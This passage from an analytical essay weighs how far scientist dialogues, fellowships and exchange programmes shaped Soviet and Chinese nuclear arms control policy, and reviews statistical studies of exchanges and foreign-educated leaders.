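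Gronlund makes a bolder claim about an older agreement, saying it is no overstatement to call a few scientists responsible for its ratification. The 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. The Soviet Union wanted to use distant seismometers, while the United States wanted to put a cable in a shaft close to the bomb. In 1988 each country set off a test and let teams from both measure it by both methods, an experiment that Gronlund says the scientists proposed. The seismic method worked, and ratification followed in 1990. She probably does overstate their role, since two governments had to open their test sites to each other, and three of the four scientists she names wrote the 2026 account, which does not mention the experiment.

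A better example of one conversation changing policy comes from a workshop in Washington in October 1991. Thomas Neff, a physicist who had written a book about uranium markets, approached Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, and suggested diluting the uranium from surplus warheads and selling it as fuel for power stations. Mikhailov liked the idea, and soon afterwards he became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and earned roughly $17 billion. The fuel met about half the needs of American reactors. Mikhailov wanted a deal because the economy was collapsing, but it was Neff who suggested this one.

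Other ideas from the same circle had less influence. A joint study group published a method for verifying that a country had dismantled its warheads, and a member of the group showed how to estimate a reactor's past plutonium output from trace elements in its graphite. An American government laboratory confirmed that the graphite method was accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it.

### A student at Columbia

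Alexander Yakovlev was a wounded war veteran and a Communist Party official when he went to Columbia University in 1958, in the first year of an official student exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. By 1987 he was a full member of the Politburo and one of Gorbachev's closest allies in opening up Soviet society. Supporters of exchange programmes often cite him as the programmes' greatest success.

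Yakovlev clearly had a high post, access to Gorbachev and influence over decisions, but it is hard to establish that Columbia changed his mind. He went home in 1959, 26 years before Gorbachev came to power, and worked in party propaganda. He wrote books attacking the United States, one as late as 1984. The books are weak evidence about his private views, since a party official could hardly have published anything friendlier, but they give little reason to think Columbia had won him over.

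Yakovlev's career also offers other explanations. In 1972 he lost his job for publishing an attack on Russian nationalism, and the party sent him to Canada as ambassador. He stayed for ten years, which gave him a much longer and more recent view of a Western democracy than his time in New York had. Gorbachev toured Canada in 1983, and the two men talked frankly. Soon afterwards, Yakovlev returned to Moscow to run the Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), whose researchers studied Western countries. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, find that even Yakovlev did not completely abandon the old Soviet stereotypes until 1988 or 1989. That was thirty years after his exchange, and by then he had also watched Gorbachev's early economic reforms fail.

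There is also a selection effect, because the Soviet government chose students it trusted. Oleg Kalugin, a KGB officer, was at Columbia the same year as Yakovlev. Yakovlev was an able official who might have reached the top without going abroad. His year in New York may have made it easier for him to imagine a United States that was not an enemy, and that could have mattered a great deal in 1987. But one famous alumnus cannot show what exchanges usually do. That requires statistical comparisons across many programmes.

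### Ideas waiting for a leader

The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel explained in the 1990s how ideas like Yakovlev's could go unused for so long and then suddenly become policy. He traced Gorbachev's "new thinking" on foreign affairs to IMEMO, whose researchers had clashed with Stalinist orthodoxy, recovered under Khrushchev, and begun to study international relations using evidence. Checkel argued that by the 1960s they already had the ideas needed for a new foreign policy, but Leonid Brezhnev's leadership was insulated from them.

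In his account, an idea usually stays dormant until a crisis makes leaders doubt what they are doing and look for something else. During this window of opportunity, leaders can take up advice that someone has already prepared. People with ideas then compete to get them adopted, and those with political skill and personal connections tend to win. Yakovlev and Evgeny Primakov, who succeeded him at IMEMO, both had such connections to Gorbachev.

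Checkel, much like Evangelista, contrasted the open American system with the centralised Soviet one, where ideas were hard to introduce but were acted on quickly once the leaders had adopted them. The test ban took six years to get from the House to the Senate, while Velikhov got approval over a weekend for American seismometers near a nuclear test site.

If Checkel is right, a network aimed at a centralised state will probably go through long periods with no visible results, even if its ideas are good and its members able. Its success will also depend on luck, because its members may retire before a receptive leader appears. His account also gives foreign contacts a smaller role than their supporters might like. The ideas had been present in Soviet institutes since the 1960s, so a foreigner who repeated them in 1985 was not necessarily adding anything.

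A weakness in the argument is that a policy window is hard to identify until someone has used it. The Soviet Union had a serious foreign policy crisis in 1968, when it invaded Czechoslovakia, but Brezhnev did not look for new ideas. The difference in 1985 may simply have been Gorbachev himself. *Institutional Dynamics in Collapsing Empires* (Checkel, 1999) itself gave individuals a large role in the Soviet case, and counted shifts in the balance of power among the triggers of change. This is difficult to turn into a prediction, since nobody in 1980 could have said when the next leader would take power or what he would want.

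### The economic explanation

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the old foreign policy had become so costly by the late 1980s that almost any Soviet leadership would have retreated, whoever was advising it.

Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and it fell sharply in the mid-1970s. Over the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster. The British government rethought its whole strategy when Britain's growth lagged Germany's by only 0.8 points a year between 1893 and 1913. The Soviet Union was also in a weaker position than Britain had been. Its economy had never been much more than half the size of the American one, even on generous estimates, and most other rich countries were on the American side. The Soviet Union was still spending 15 to 20 per cent of its output on defence, at least four times the American share, while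 subsidising allies in Eastern Europe.

The Soviet Union was falling behind in technology too. In 1987, Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers and American ones made nearly 8.7 million. Western firms had begun to share research and spread production across borders, especially in industries with military uses such as electronics and aerospace, but Soviet firms were shut out. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles and hydrogen bombs by pouring resources into them. With a stagnant economy and no access to foreign firms, it could not easily repeat this with microchips. Better relations with the West would reduce the cost of the arms race and might bring in technology.

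The timing of Gorbachev's arms control proposals fits an economic explanation. He at first planned to increase military spending and escalated the war in Afghanistan, because he expected his first economic reforms to pay for both. The reforms failed, and the budget deficit grew from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, he made his most radical proposals and turned to the most radical new thinkers only then. He announced the cut of half a million troops in December 1988.

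Their best evidence comes from people who disliked the new ideas. If those ideas had been necessary for the change, conservatives looking at the same economy should have reached different conclusions, but many agreed with Gorbachev that the country could not go on as it was. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who took part in the failed 1991 coup against Gorbachev, later said the Soviet Union had absolutely had to get out of the Cold War because it lacked the power to oppose the West. Igor Belousov, who headed the commission in charge of the arms industry, told colleagues during negotiations over the START treaty on long-range missiles that "we need START like we need bread and water". Conservatives had a clear motive to claim afterwards that Gorbachev had thrown away a strong position, which makes their admissions more credible.

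Robert English replies in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that Brooks and Wohlforth's argument neglects the influence of the new thinkers. Brooks and Wohlforth say that ideas may explain particular decisions, while economic pressure explains the general direction of Soviet policy.

### Evidence that could separate the two

The turn in 1988 fits both accounts, because Checkel also expects leaders to reach for new ideas when a crisis deepens. Gorbachev's earlier decisions are better evidence. He stopped nuclear tests in 1985 and admitted the seismologists in 1986, while he was still planning to spend more on the military, so he can't have been acting mainly to save money. But neither step proves that he had absorbed a new idea. Khrushchev had also stopped testing unilaterally, in 1958, and a moratorium was an easy way to embarrass an American president who refused to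 join.

The conservatives' agreement is ambiguous too, because everyone in the Soviet system had to follow the leader. An official might have gone along with Gorbachev out of obedience and later persuaded himself that there had been no alternative. Ruling this out would require evidence of what such people said in private before Gorbachev made his own view clear. Some of this evidence exists from when the new thinkers were still far from power, and it favours Brooks and Wohlforth. In 1980 and 1981, Brezhnev and his colleagues privately ruled out sending troops into Poland because they thought it was beyond their means, and in 1982 Brezhnev lectured his commanders about military spending.

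Poverty, however, does not always make a state more accommodating. North Korea's economy collapsed in the 1990s, and its government went on to build nuclear weapons. A large arsenal may make concessions easier, because a government with thousands of warheads could give up troops and allies without fearing invasion. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues that any explanation of the Soviet collapse must centre on nuclear weapons.

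The most promising evidence is in decisions where the economy left several options open. Early in 1987, Yakovlev urged Gorbachev to stop making a deal on intermediate-range missiles conditional on American limits on missile defence. Gorbachev dropped the condition at the end of February, and the two countries signed the treaty in December. Sagdeev's studies had found that the Soviet Union could defeat Reagan's system cheaply, which made the concession safer. Advisers with foreign contacts seem to have changed the terms of this agreement, but Politburo records show that Yegor Ligachev and Nikolai Ryzhkov, two of the more conservative leaders, argued for greater concessions on the same missiles.

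Wohlforth accepts in *Ideology and the Cold War* that new documents may never settle the matter. From what is known now, economic decline probably made a Soviet retreat very likely by the end of the 1980s, with or without foreign contacts. The contacts had more effect on how the retreat happened, especially on how much the Soviet Union let outsiders see. This effect is smaller than their supporters claim, but it is still important because a declining power frightens its rivals much more if it hides its weapons than if it lets those rivals inspect them.

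### What the leaders said afterwards

Soviet leaders later gave scientists generous credit. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, traced the new thinking to the Russell-Einstein manifesto, which included the line "We have to learn to think in a new way," as von Hippel (2024) notes in *Not just Oppenheimer*. Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that a great stimulus to act had come from Russian and American scientists' models of nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities could cause.

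Both men had reasons to prefer this version. A leader who has given up an empire would rather be remembered for listening to scientists than for running out of money. Gorbachev had made a different argument privately at a Politburo meeting in October 1986, when he warned that another round of the arms race would end in defeat because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". Because he said this in private and at the time, it is better evidence than an interview 14 years later. But he was speaking to colleagues who cared about Soviet power, and he may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade them.

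The later statements deserve some weight, because praising American scientists did Gorbachev no good in Russia, where critics already accused him of serving foreign interests. He may well have been sincere about nuclear winter. But a leader horrified by nuclear war can respond by building more weapons to deter it, as Gorbachev's predecessors had done. The manifesto that Shevardnadze credited had been in print since 1955, and nobody needed to attend a conference to read it. When they credited the scientists, neither man named a decision he would have made differently without them.

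## What did foreign dialogues and fellowships change in China's nuclear policy?

China keeps most of its records on nuclear policy closed, so historians know even less about what its leaders heard from scientists than about what Soviet leaders heard. But hardly anyone in China worked on arms control in the mid-1980s, so it is fairly easy to see what foreigners helped to build. Over the next 15 years, American scientists and foundations helped to create a profession of Chinese arms control experts. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but it now has the fastest-growing nuclear arsenal in the world.

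### A physicist with something to offer

Wolfgang Panofsky, a former director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, chaired a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that held private talks on arms control with Soviet scientists. In 1988 he tried to start similar talks with China. Wang (2019) reconstructs how he went about it in *Controlled Exchanges*, using Panofsky's diary, a transcript of the first meeting and Chinese memoirs.

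Panofsky could get a hearing in China because the government wanted his scientific expertise. The Cultural Revolution had left Chinese science at least a decade behind, and Panofsky was the official adviser on a large particle collider the government was building in Beijing. The job gave him regular access to senior scientists and political leaders who had no particular interest in discussing nuclear weapons with an American.

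T. D. Lee, a Nobel Prize-winning Chinese American physicist, had recommended him for it. In 1946 China's Nationalist government had sent Lee and another student, Zhu Guangya, to the United States to learn how to make atomic bombs. American security rules prevented that, so they studied physics. Lee stayed, while Zhu went home in 1950 and became the technical leader of the Chinese bomb programme.

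On 23 May 1988, Panofsky met with about 30 Chinese participants at the Institute of High Energy Physics. The only other American was a student taking notes. The chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb and one of the main architects of its nuclear tests attended. After first seeing the list of names, Panofsky called it "somewhat frightening" in his diary. Zhu and Zhou Peiyuan, a physicist who had attended early Pugwash conferences, stayed away.

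Panofsky told the group that conversations between American and Soviet scientists had helped bring about the ABM Treaty. He said the treaty was especially good for China, whose small arsenal would not have to get past a missile defence. The group asked who paid for his committee and whether the American government took its advice. He said that private foundations paid for it and that he could not be certain its advice had influenced any decision. Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine, but none of the Chinese participants directly questioned their own government's policy.

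Only Zhu could keep the talks going, so Lee arranged a lunch between him and Panofsky for the next day. Lee also wrote to Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who still had influence over defence policy, to vouch for Panofsky's good intentions. Zhu mentioned some "political sensitivity" but promised to do his best. In October, members of Panofsky's committee came to Beijing for two days of talks with six Chinese experts. Contacts lapsed after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, and resumed in October 1991, when Zhu led a delegation to California. That year China set up the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, chaired by Zhu, as a permanent counterpart to the American committee.

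### How China supervised the talks

Panofsky did not know at the time how closely Zhu was managing the Chinese side. Hu Side, a weapons designer who took part in the talks, described Zhu's role in an essay written after Zhu died in 2011. Zhu had to get clearance for the talks from the Central Military Commission, which commands the Chinese armed forces. During the October meeting, Hu and his colleagues reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested what questions to ask and what opinions to express. At the closing banquet, Panofsky started to tell Zhu how the discussions had gone, but Zhu wasn't interested in the details, presumably because he had already heard them.

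All the members of the new Chinese group worked for the government, and Zhu declined to seek money from foreign foundations for Chinese arms control research. State Department officials also briefed the Americans before the October trip, and the Americans kept the U.S. government informed about the talks, but they could still disagree with its policy in front of foreigners.

Zhu's supervision makes it very hard to tell whether the Americans persuaded anyone, because a participant voicing opinions that his superior suggested the night before reveals little about his own. It also gave the Americans an unusually good way to reach the government. Participants in most dialogues can't be sure that anyone important will read their report, but Zhu, the head of the weapons programme, asked for one every evening.

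Zhu had practical reasons to listen. In 1963 he had argued in a report for the Chinese premier, "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam", that the superpowers' partial test ban was meant to stop China from getting the bomb. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, ended atmospheric nuclear tests over the objections of those running the weapons programme. Zhu and his colleagues realised that international politics could suddenly restrict their work, and they expected the United States to propose a ban on all tests, so they persuaded the government to speed up underground testing that same year. When the Americans proposed a complete ban in 1992, Zhu and his colleagues obtained a second accelerated series of tests, meant to perfect a neutron bomb and make other warheads smaller.

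The American government also gained from contact between weapons scientists. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the Chinese nuclear physicist Yang Fujia arranged for American laboratory scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. The visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more accurately. Each government therefore had reasons to allow such contacts that were unrelated to being persuaded.

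Wang nevertheless thinks that Zhu changed from a bomb maker into an advocate of arms control. In California in 1991, Zhu said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons and that all nuclear powers should promise not to use them first. This is weak evidence of a change, because it was close to China's official position. A paper he co-wrote in 1992 is better evidence. It argued that new weapons usually set off a new round of the arms race, and that honest technical evaluation could show leaders that some were not worth developing. Zhu was also pressing for more tests at about that time, perhaps because he thought a small arsenal was enough but wanted to finish testing it before a ban.

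### Li Bin and the fellowships

Zhu refused foreign money, but others accepted it. Kulacki (2014), in *Nuclear Arms Control in China Today*, recalls that the Ford, Carnegie and MacArthur foundations and the Ploughshares Fund spent fairly modest sums in the 1990s training a small group of arms control specialists from China's weapons laboratories.

The physicist Li Bin was one of the best-known participants. According to his Nautilus Institute biography, *Li Bin* (2001), he won a two-year MacArthur Foundation fellowship in 1994. He spent the first year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, training in international relations and arms control, and the second at Princeton, where he worked on the test ban and missile defence. He went home in the summer of 1996, and within weeks his government sent him to Geneva as a technical adviser to its test ban negotiators.

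According to the same biography, Li already had an interest in arms control and a relevant post before he applied, so the fellowship can't explain either. He began studying arms control in 1990 at the graduate school of China's nuclear weapons academy, while working part-time for the defence commission where Zhu was a senior figure. After his doctorate in 1993, he joined the technical group that supported the Chinese negotiators in Geneva. He also reached Geneva very late. The last round of talks began at the end of July 1996, and on 29 July China carried out its final test and announced that it would stop testing. Li may have improved the technical advice that the delegation received, but he is unlikely to have affected whether China would sign.

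The fellowship probably had more influence on what Li did next. He set up an arms control research division at his weapons institute, left in 1999 to found an academic centre with Ploughshares money, and then moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he started China's first specialised training programme in science and arms control. The Ford Foundation paid for summer symposia there from 2002 to 2008, and a winter course in 2008 trained scholars from nearly 30 universities. The armed forces and the nuclear weapons industry sent officials to such programmes and gradually set up their own arms control units. Shen Dingli, another physicist, had followed a similar path a few years earlier. After two years at Princeton, he returned in 1991 to teach arms control at Fudan University in Shanghai.

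Kulacki, who worked on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, saw the results at a conference in Hangzhou in October 2014. The weapons laboratories had sent many young arms control specialists, although most arms control work there was still part-time. Former trainees had risen through the bureaucracy and were paying for the work with Chinese funds. This is good evidence that the effect lasted, because institutions rarely spend their own money for 15 years only to please a former donor.

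Without the dialogue and the fellowships, China's arms control profession would probably have been smaller, started later and stayed mostly inside the weapons laboratories. Its early growth closely followed foreign contact. The first group of Chinese scientists working on arms control dates from 1988, the year of Panofsky's visit, and the two people who later taught the subject at two leading universities had both learned much of it in the United States. China would probably have trained some experts anyway. It needed negotiators, and Zhu was already enlarging the arms control staff in September 1990.

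### The Ford Foundation's larger project

Arms control was a small part of what American foundations paid for in China. Huo, Parmar and Perez Mena (2026), in *The Ford Foundation and the development of international relations in China*, used the foundation's archives to examine how it helped build the academic study of world politics there. Between 1984 and 1992, a Ford-supported committee gave fellowships to 102 Chinese scholars, 39 of them for doctorates. Ford paid roughly half of the programme's cost of about $4 million. At least ten of the 25 leading Chinese theorists of international relations received Ford money at some point.

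Several of these people became close to China's leaders. Wang Jisi, a Ford grantee, for example, ran a strategy institute at the Communist Party's training school from 2001 to 2009 and sat on the foreign ministry's advisory committee. He was reputed to be the strategist behind President Hu Jintao's foreign policy, and he favoured stable relations with the United States.

Huo and colleagues argue that Ford profoundly shaped US-China relations by drawing the Chinese elite towards a liberal view of the world. Their evidence about universities is strong. Chinese publishers issued two translations of Western works on international relations between 1978 and 1990, and 74 between 2001 and 2007. Their evidence about government policy is much weaker, because it mostly shows who received grants and what posts they held. Wang Jisi may have softened Chinese policy towards the United States, or Hu may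 have chosen an adviser who already agreed with him.

Chinese officials and academics had asked for the Ford Foundation's help, and its 102 fellows were few compared with the about one million students China sent abroad between 1978 and 2006. In what they call a speculative counterfactual, Huo and colleagues suggest that without Ford, the field would have become professional later and remained more Marxist, but the state's own needs would still have pushed China to open up to some extent.

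Some of the training also worked against its sponsors' hopes. Yan Xuetong, another grantee, became a prominent critic of American double standards, and his work is among the evidence that Ford helped equip scholars to challenge the American-led order as well as join it. In arms control, the study lists as one benefit of Ford's support that Chinese specialists became better at explaining their country's security interests. That skill can help a government resist limits on its weapons as easily as accept them.

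### Two treaties

Panofsky believed the dialogue helped bring China into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals. His committee explained that the American and Soviet programmes for this had failed, and he thought the argument probably helped remove a Chinese objection to the treaty.

He Zuoxiu, a theoretical physicist who had worked on the Chinese bomb, was one of the people Panofsky was trying to convince. He eventually turned against peaceful nuclear explosions, but told interviewers in 2014 and 2016 that Panofsky's argument had nothing to do with it. He said he had realised on his own that the explosions would cause unacceptable radioactive pollution. Neither man is a neutral witness, since Panofsky would have liked to think he had been persuasive and He had little to gain from saying that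 an American changed his mind. Wang concludes that, without better access to Chinese archives, nobody can tell whether either man affected policy.

The dates count against Panofsky's account. When China announced in August 1991 that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, his group had met Chinese scientists only twice, both times in 1988. The treaty did not forbid nuclear-armed states from carrying out peaceful nuclear explosions, so China could join without giving them up, and its negotiators kept demanding the right to them in the test ban talks until June 1996. France, the other recognised nuclear power outside the treaty, had announced two months before China that it would join, which would have left China as the only one outside. China was also trying to repair its reputation after Tiananmen. It would very probably have joined without the dialogue.

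China's signing of the test ban is a stronger candidate for a change that the dialogues helped bring about, because the ban limited China's own weapons. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who took part in the dialogue for decades, counted the signature among its important achievements. *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements* (Leveringhaus, 2025) also credits China's expert community with helping to bring it about. But *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) found that China signed despite deep reservations among its military scientists, the same community Panofsky had been talking to.

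In their account, the leadership gave way mainly to international pressure. China carried out one or two tests a year during the negotiations (Johnson 2013, *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*), and after France's last test in January 1996 it was the only country still testing. Japan froze its grants to China in protest. People demonstrated outside Chinese embassies in Central Asia, and most developing countries, which China claimed to champion, supported the ban. When China announced it would stop testing, it said it was partly responding to the appeal of countries without nuclear weapons.

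This fits Johnston's findings in *Social States*. He studied Chinese diplomats in several security institutions, including the test ban talks and the ASEAN Regional Forum, and concluded that contact with other countries' diplomats had led China to accept limits that its material interests did not require. He explains China's acceptance of the test ban mainly by social influence, or concern for status, but found more signs of persuasion among the diplomats who dealt with the regional forum.

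Johnston's conclusion rests partly on anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001. *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson 2012), a review of the book, points out how hard it is to gather evidence that socialisation changed individual officials and that those officials then changed what China did. China could instead have signed for money, since Japan had frozen aid, but Japan left its much larger loans alone, so testing cost China little. The wish for a good reputation seems to best explain why China signed. The pressure came mostly from governments and from negotiations that every nuclear power had joined, with Panofsky's seminars and the foundations' fellowships playing a minor part.

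The experts may have contributed most by making the test ban treaty easier for China to accept. Because they had foreseen a ban, China finished its second accelerated series of tests hours before it announced that it would stop testing. The tests of the 1990s helped China develop a smaller warhead that now arms some of its long-range missiles. The treaty still limits what China can do, because a very different warhead would probably need new tests. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it. In February 2026, the American government accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020. China called the accusation groundless.

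### The laboratories stop talking

The closest cooperation between American and Chinese weapons scientists began in the 1990s, after the dialogue brought together experts from both countries' nuclear laboratories. The American laboratories provided sensors, computers and software, and worked with Chinese institutes to demonstrate how to guard and track nuclear material. This helped to prevent theft, a benefit that did not depend on anyone's view of the size of China's arsenal.

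The programme ended in 1999. A US congressional committee had accused China of stealing nuclear weapons secrets in the Cox Report, and investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, of spying. Prosecutors later dropped all but one of the 59 charges against him, but the exchanges did not recover. In 2017 the Chinese government was still demanding an apology for the report, and an acknowledgement that the earlier cooperation had been legal, before it would agree to broader cooperation.

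The smaller dialogue between the academies survived, partly because it involved conversation rather than equipment. *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (Meier and Staack, 2022) reports that several official forums stopped during Donald Trump's first term and that most attempts to revive them failed. China had strictly controlled the dialogue from the beginning, but American politics did at least as much as Chinese control to break up the wider network.

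### A profession without a veto

American government assessments put China's arsenal at about 200 warheads in 2019. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that it had about 620 by July 2026. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. These figures are uncertain, and Kristensen and colleagues' total depends on the assumption that China has already made many warheads for missiles it is still deploying. Even the highest recent American projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the current American stockpile. But the arsenal is clearly growing, and China has built three large fields of missile silos that could hold more than 300 long-range missiles.

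Chinese speakers at Hangzhou in 2014 had given no hint of this. One described an "asymmetric stability" in which China was comfortable with far fewer weapons than the United States. Speakers from the nuclear industry insisted that China would not expand reprocessing of spent fuel, which produces plutonium, beyond experimental plants for the foreseeable future. China has since finished a demonstration plant and started building two more. The speakers may have described the policy of 2014 accurately, but they could not tell their foreign colleagues how it would change.

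Several Chinese experts were as surprised as foreigners when satellite images revealed the silo fields in 2021, according to Leveringhaus. In *The Bomb is Back*, Zhao (2026) reports that the state now excludes many of its own nuclear policy experts from internal discussions of strategy. In 2019, for example, Fu Cong, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told an international conference that launching missiles on warning of an attack would be incompatible with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Zhao says that China was already pursuing the ability to launch on warning and that Fu apparently did not know. If so, persuading the country's most senior arms control diplomat would have had no effect on that decision. Dialogues with Chinese experts on AI safety face the same risk.

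China's arms control experts had the most influence when leaders already wanted a small arsenal, so their role in China's restraint is easy to overstate. Zhao argues that this restraint came mostly from poverty and the choices of individual leaders. Mao Zedong saw no point in a poor country competing with much richer ones. Deng Xiaoping told the armed forces in 1985 to be patient, and he decided not to deploy the neutron bomb after China developed it in 1988. Xi Jinping has more money and believes more strongly in the political value of nuclear weapons. The experts could not stop the expansion once the leadership wanted it, which suggests that they were not the main reason the arsenal had stayed small. They may have delayed the expansion, but there is little evidence of that.

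The experts had also never fully adopted the American view of what arms control was for. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu, 2025) describes a separate Chinese tradition of protecting the country's military modernisation, putting military strength ahead of reassuring rivals, and valuing secrecy. A government that follows this tradition can discuss arms control knowledgeably while building more weapons. China's November 2025 statement on arms control, its first full one since the silos came to light, did not acknowledge the build-up, according to Arms Control Today.

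Sincere belief in the American theory could lead to the same result. Panofsky had told the Chinese scientists in 1988 that the ABM Treaty made their small arsenal safe. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 and kept developing missile defences. A Chinese expert who had accepted Panofsky's reasoning would then have had grounds to recommend more missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* notes that Chinese analysts have long cited American missile defence as a main reason for expanding the arsenal. The dialogue could therefore have taught people how to think about nuclear stability without limiting the number of weapons.

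The profession could become useful again if a future Chinese leader wants nuclear limits, as the Soviet institutes did when Gorbachev took power. But the people trained in the 1990s are nearing retirement, and their successors work under closer political supervision. Leveringhaus expects the next generation to know less about strategy and to speak less freely to foreigners. A leader who wanted an agreement might then have to rely on advisers who have never discussed one with an American.

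## What do studies of many exchange programmes and trained officials find?

Researchers have compared large numbers of countries, leaders or military officers to learn what exchanges usually do, since a few famous cases cannot show this. Most of these studies find that contact with a democratic country is associated with more liberal or friendlier behaviour afterwards, although some evidence links American military training to coups. It is hard in such comparisons to separate the effect of a programme from the effect of how participants were selected. A few recent experiments avoid this problem by using a lottery to decide which officials to teach.

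### How a useless programme can look effective

Suppose a government has 1,000 officials who might one day deal with AI. Two hundred already worry about its risks, and half of those will come to support compulsory testing of new models within five years, with or without a fellowship. One in ten of the other 800 will too. A fellowship then takes 50 officials. Worried officials are keener to apply, so 40 of the fellows come from that group and 10 from the rest.

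If the fellowship has no effect, 21 of the 50 fellows (42 per cent) will still support compulsory testing, as will 159 of the 950 officials who stayed at home (about 17 per cent). An evaluator would find that fellows were two and a half times as likely to support testing, but the whole difference would come from who applied.

A researcher who had asked everyone about AI beforehand could compare worried fellows with worried officials who stayed at home, and would find that half of each group supported testing. Statistical controls make the same kind of comparison, but only on recorded traits, and datasets rarely include ambition or a minister's good opinion. Selection also happens between countries, because governments decide whom to invite and whom to allow to go.

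### Exchanges and freedom at home

The political scientist Carol Atkinson expected exchange participants to bring liberal ideas home if they mixed closely with local people, shared an identity with their hosts, and held an influential position after they returned. Foreign officers at American military schools meet these conditions fairly well. They often bring their families and live in ordinary neighbourhoods, they share a profession with their American classmates, and they must return home, where they already have rank. By contrast, foreign students at American universities often spend their time with compatriots, and many stay in the United States. Of about 80,000 Chinese students and scholars who arrived between 1979 and 1989, only 26,000 had gone back by 1991.

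Atkinson's *Does Soft Power Matter?* (2010) tested these ideas on 157 countries between 1980 and 2006, controlling for democracy, wealth, war and other likely causes of repression. In an average country, taking part in military exchanges was associated with a 7.8 per cent higher likelihood of a good score for civil freedoms such as speech, religion and political participation. Sending many university students instead of few was associated with a 2 per cent higher likelihood. Neither kind of exchange had a discernible effect on torture, political killings, disappearances or political imprisonment.

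The gap between officers and students fits Atkinson's conditions, but she did not measure the conditions themselves, and officers differ from students in other ways. She notes that the American government often excludes or restricts countries with poor human rights records. A government that starts jailing its critics may therefore lose its places at the military schools, which would produce the same correlation even if the training had no effect. She points out that 57 highly authoritarian countries took part at some time, so the programmes were not limited to democracies. But because records were poor, she could measure only whether a country took part in a given year, so a country that sent a handful of officers counts the same as one that sent hundreds.

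The timing of the effect is also odd. When Atkinson tried gaps of one to six years between the exchange and the outcome, the association with military exchanges was strongest after one year and only about a third as strong after six. The association should have grown if officers were spreading what they had learned as they rose through the ranks. A temporary improvement in relations with Washington could explain the pattern more easily, since it could bring both invitations and better behaviour.

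The economist Antonio Spilimbergo studied university students from and in almost every country. Spilimbergo (2009), in *Democracy and Foreign Education*, concluded that people educated abroad promote democracy at home, but only if they studied in democratic countries. His earlier draft, *Foreign Students and Democracy* (2006), sets out the method. Using UNESCO records of where students went from 1950 to 2003, he estimated an equation that, in words, is:

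democracy now = α × democracy five years ago + β × schooling + γ × students abroad + δ × democracy in host countries + country effects + year effects

"Students abroad" is the number of students abroad relative to the home population, and "democracy in host countries" is the average democracy score of the countries where they studied, weighted by the number of students in each. All the terms on the right side of the equation are measured five years earlier, except the country and year effects. The country effects remove the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its colonial history, and the year effects remove worldwide trends.

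Spilimbergo found that δ, the effect of host countries' democracy, was positive under three indices of democracy and most of the methods he tried. But γ, the effect of the number of students, was mostly indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't fit well with the idea that students carry democracy home. A country with 50 students abroad, all in Paris, gets the same host score as one with 50,000 there, yet the second should change more. A term that multiplied student numbers by host democracy was also generally insignificant. The results fit the idea better in countries with fewer than three million people, where a few graduates can make more difference. In those countries, student numbers did predict democracy on two of the three indices.

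Students may also choose where to study because of political changes already under way. Chilean students began moving towards democratic countries in the early 1980s, about five years before Chile's regime changed. Spilimbergo tested whether democracy at home predicted where students went five years later, and mostly found that it did not. This makes one form of reverse causation less likely, but the test covers only the effect of past democracy, so it can't rule out that students chose where to study because they expected political change.

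### Leaders who studied in the West

Most exchange students never gain power, so a small average effect on countries could hide a large effect on the few who do. Gift and Krcmaric therefore studied only leaders in *Who Democratizes?* (2017). They argue that a Western university teaches future leaders to prefer democracy and gives them foreign connections that change what they stand to gain or lose from it. Their Washington Post summary, *Say You're Leading a Country. Does Having a Western Education Matter?* (2015), covers more than 500 leaders who held power for at least three years in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Those who had studied in the West were about four times as likely to preside over a transition to democracy as other leaders who inherited a similar situation.

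Countries that are ready for reform may prefer leaders with a foreign degree. To check this, Krcmaric and Gift looked at leaders who took over after a predecessor died of natural causes, when the timing of the change had nothing to do with politics. Western-educated leaders still democratised more often. However, only the timing is random in these cases, and the people who choose the successor can still pick a Western graduate because they want reform.

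Barceló (2018), in *Are Western-Educated Leaders Less Prone to Initiate Militarized Disputes?*, found a similar pattern in foreign policy, which is closer to arms control. Among more than 900 leaders of 147 non-Western countries between 1947 and 2001, those who had attended a university in a Western democracy started fewer military disputes. The result held after he controlled for other aspects of the leaders' backgrounds and for fixed differences between countries.

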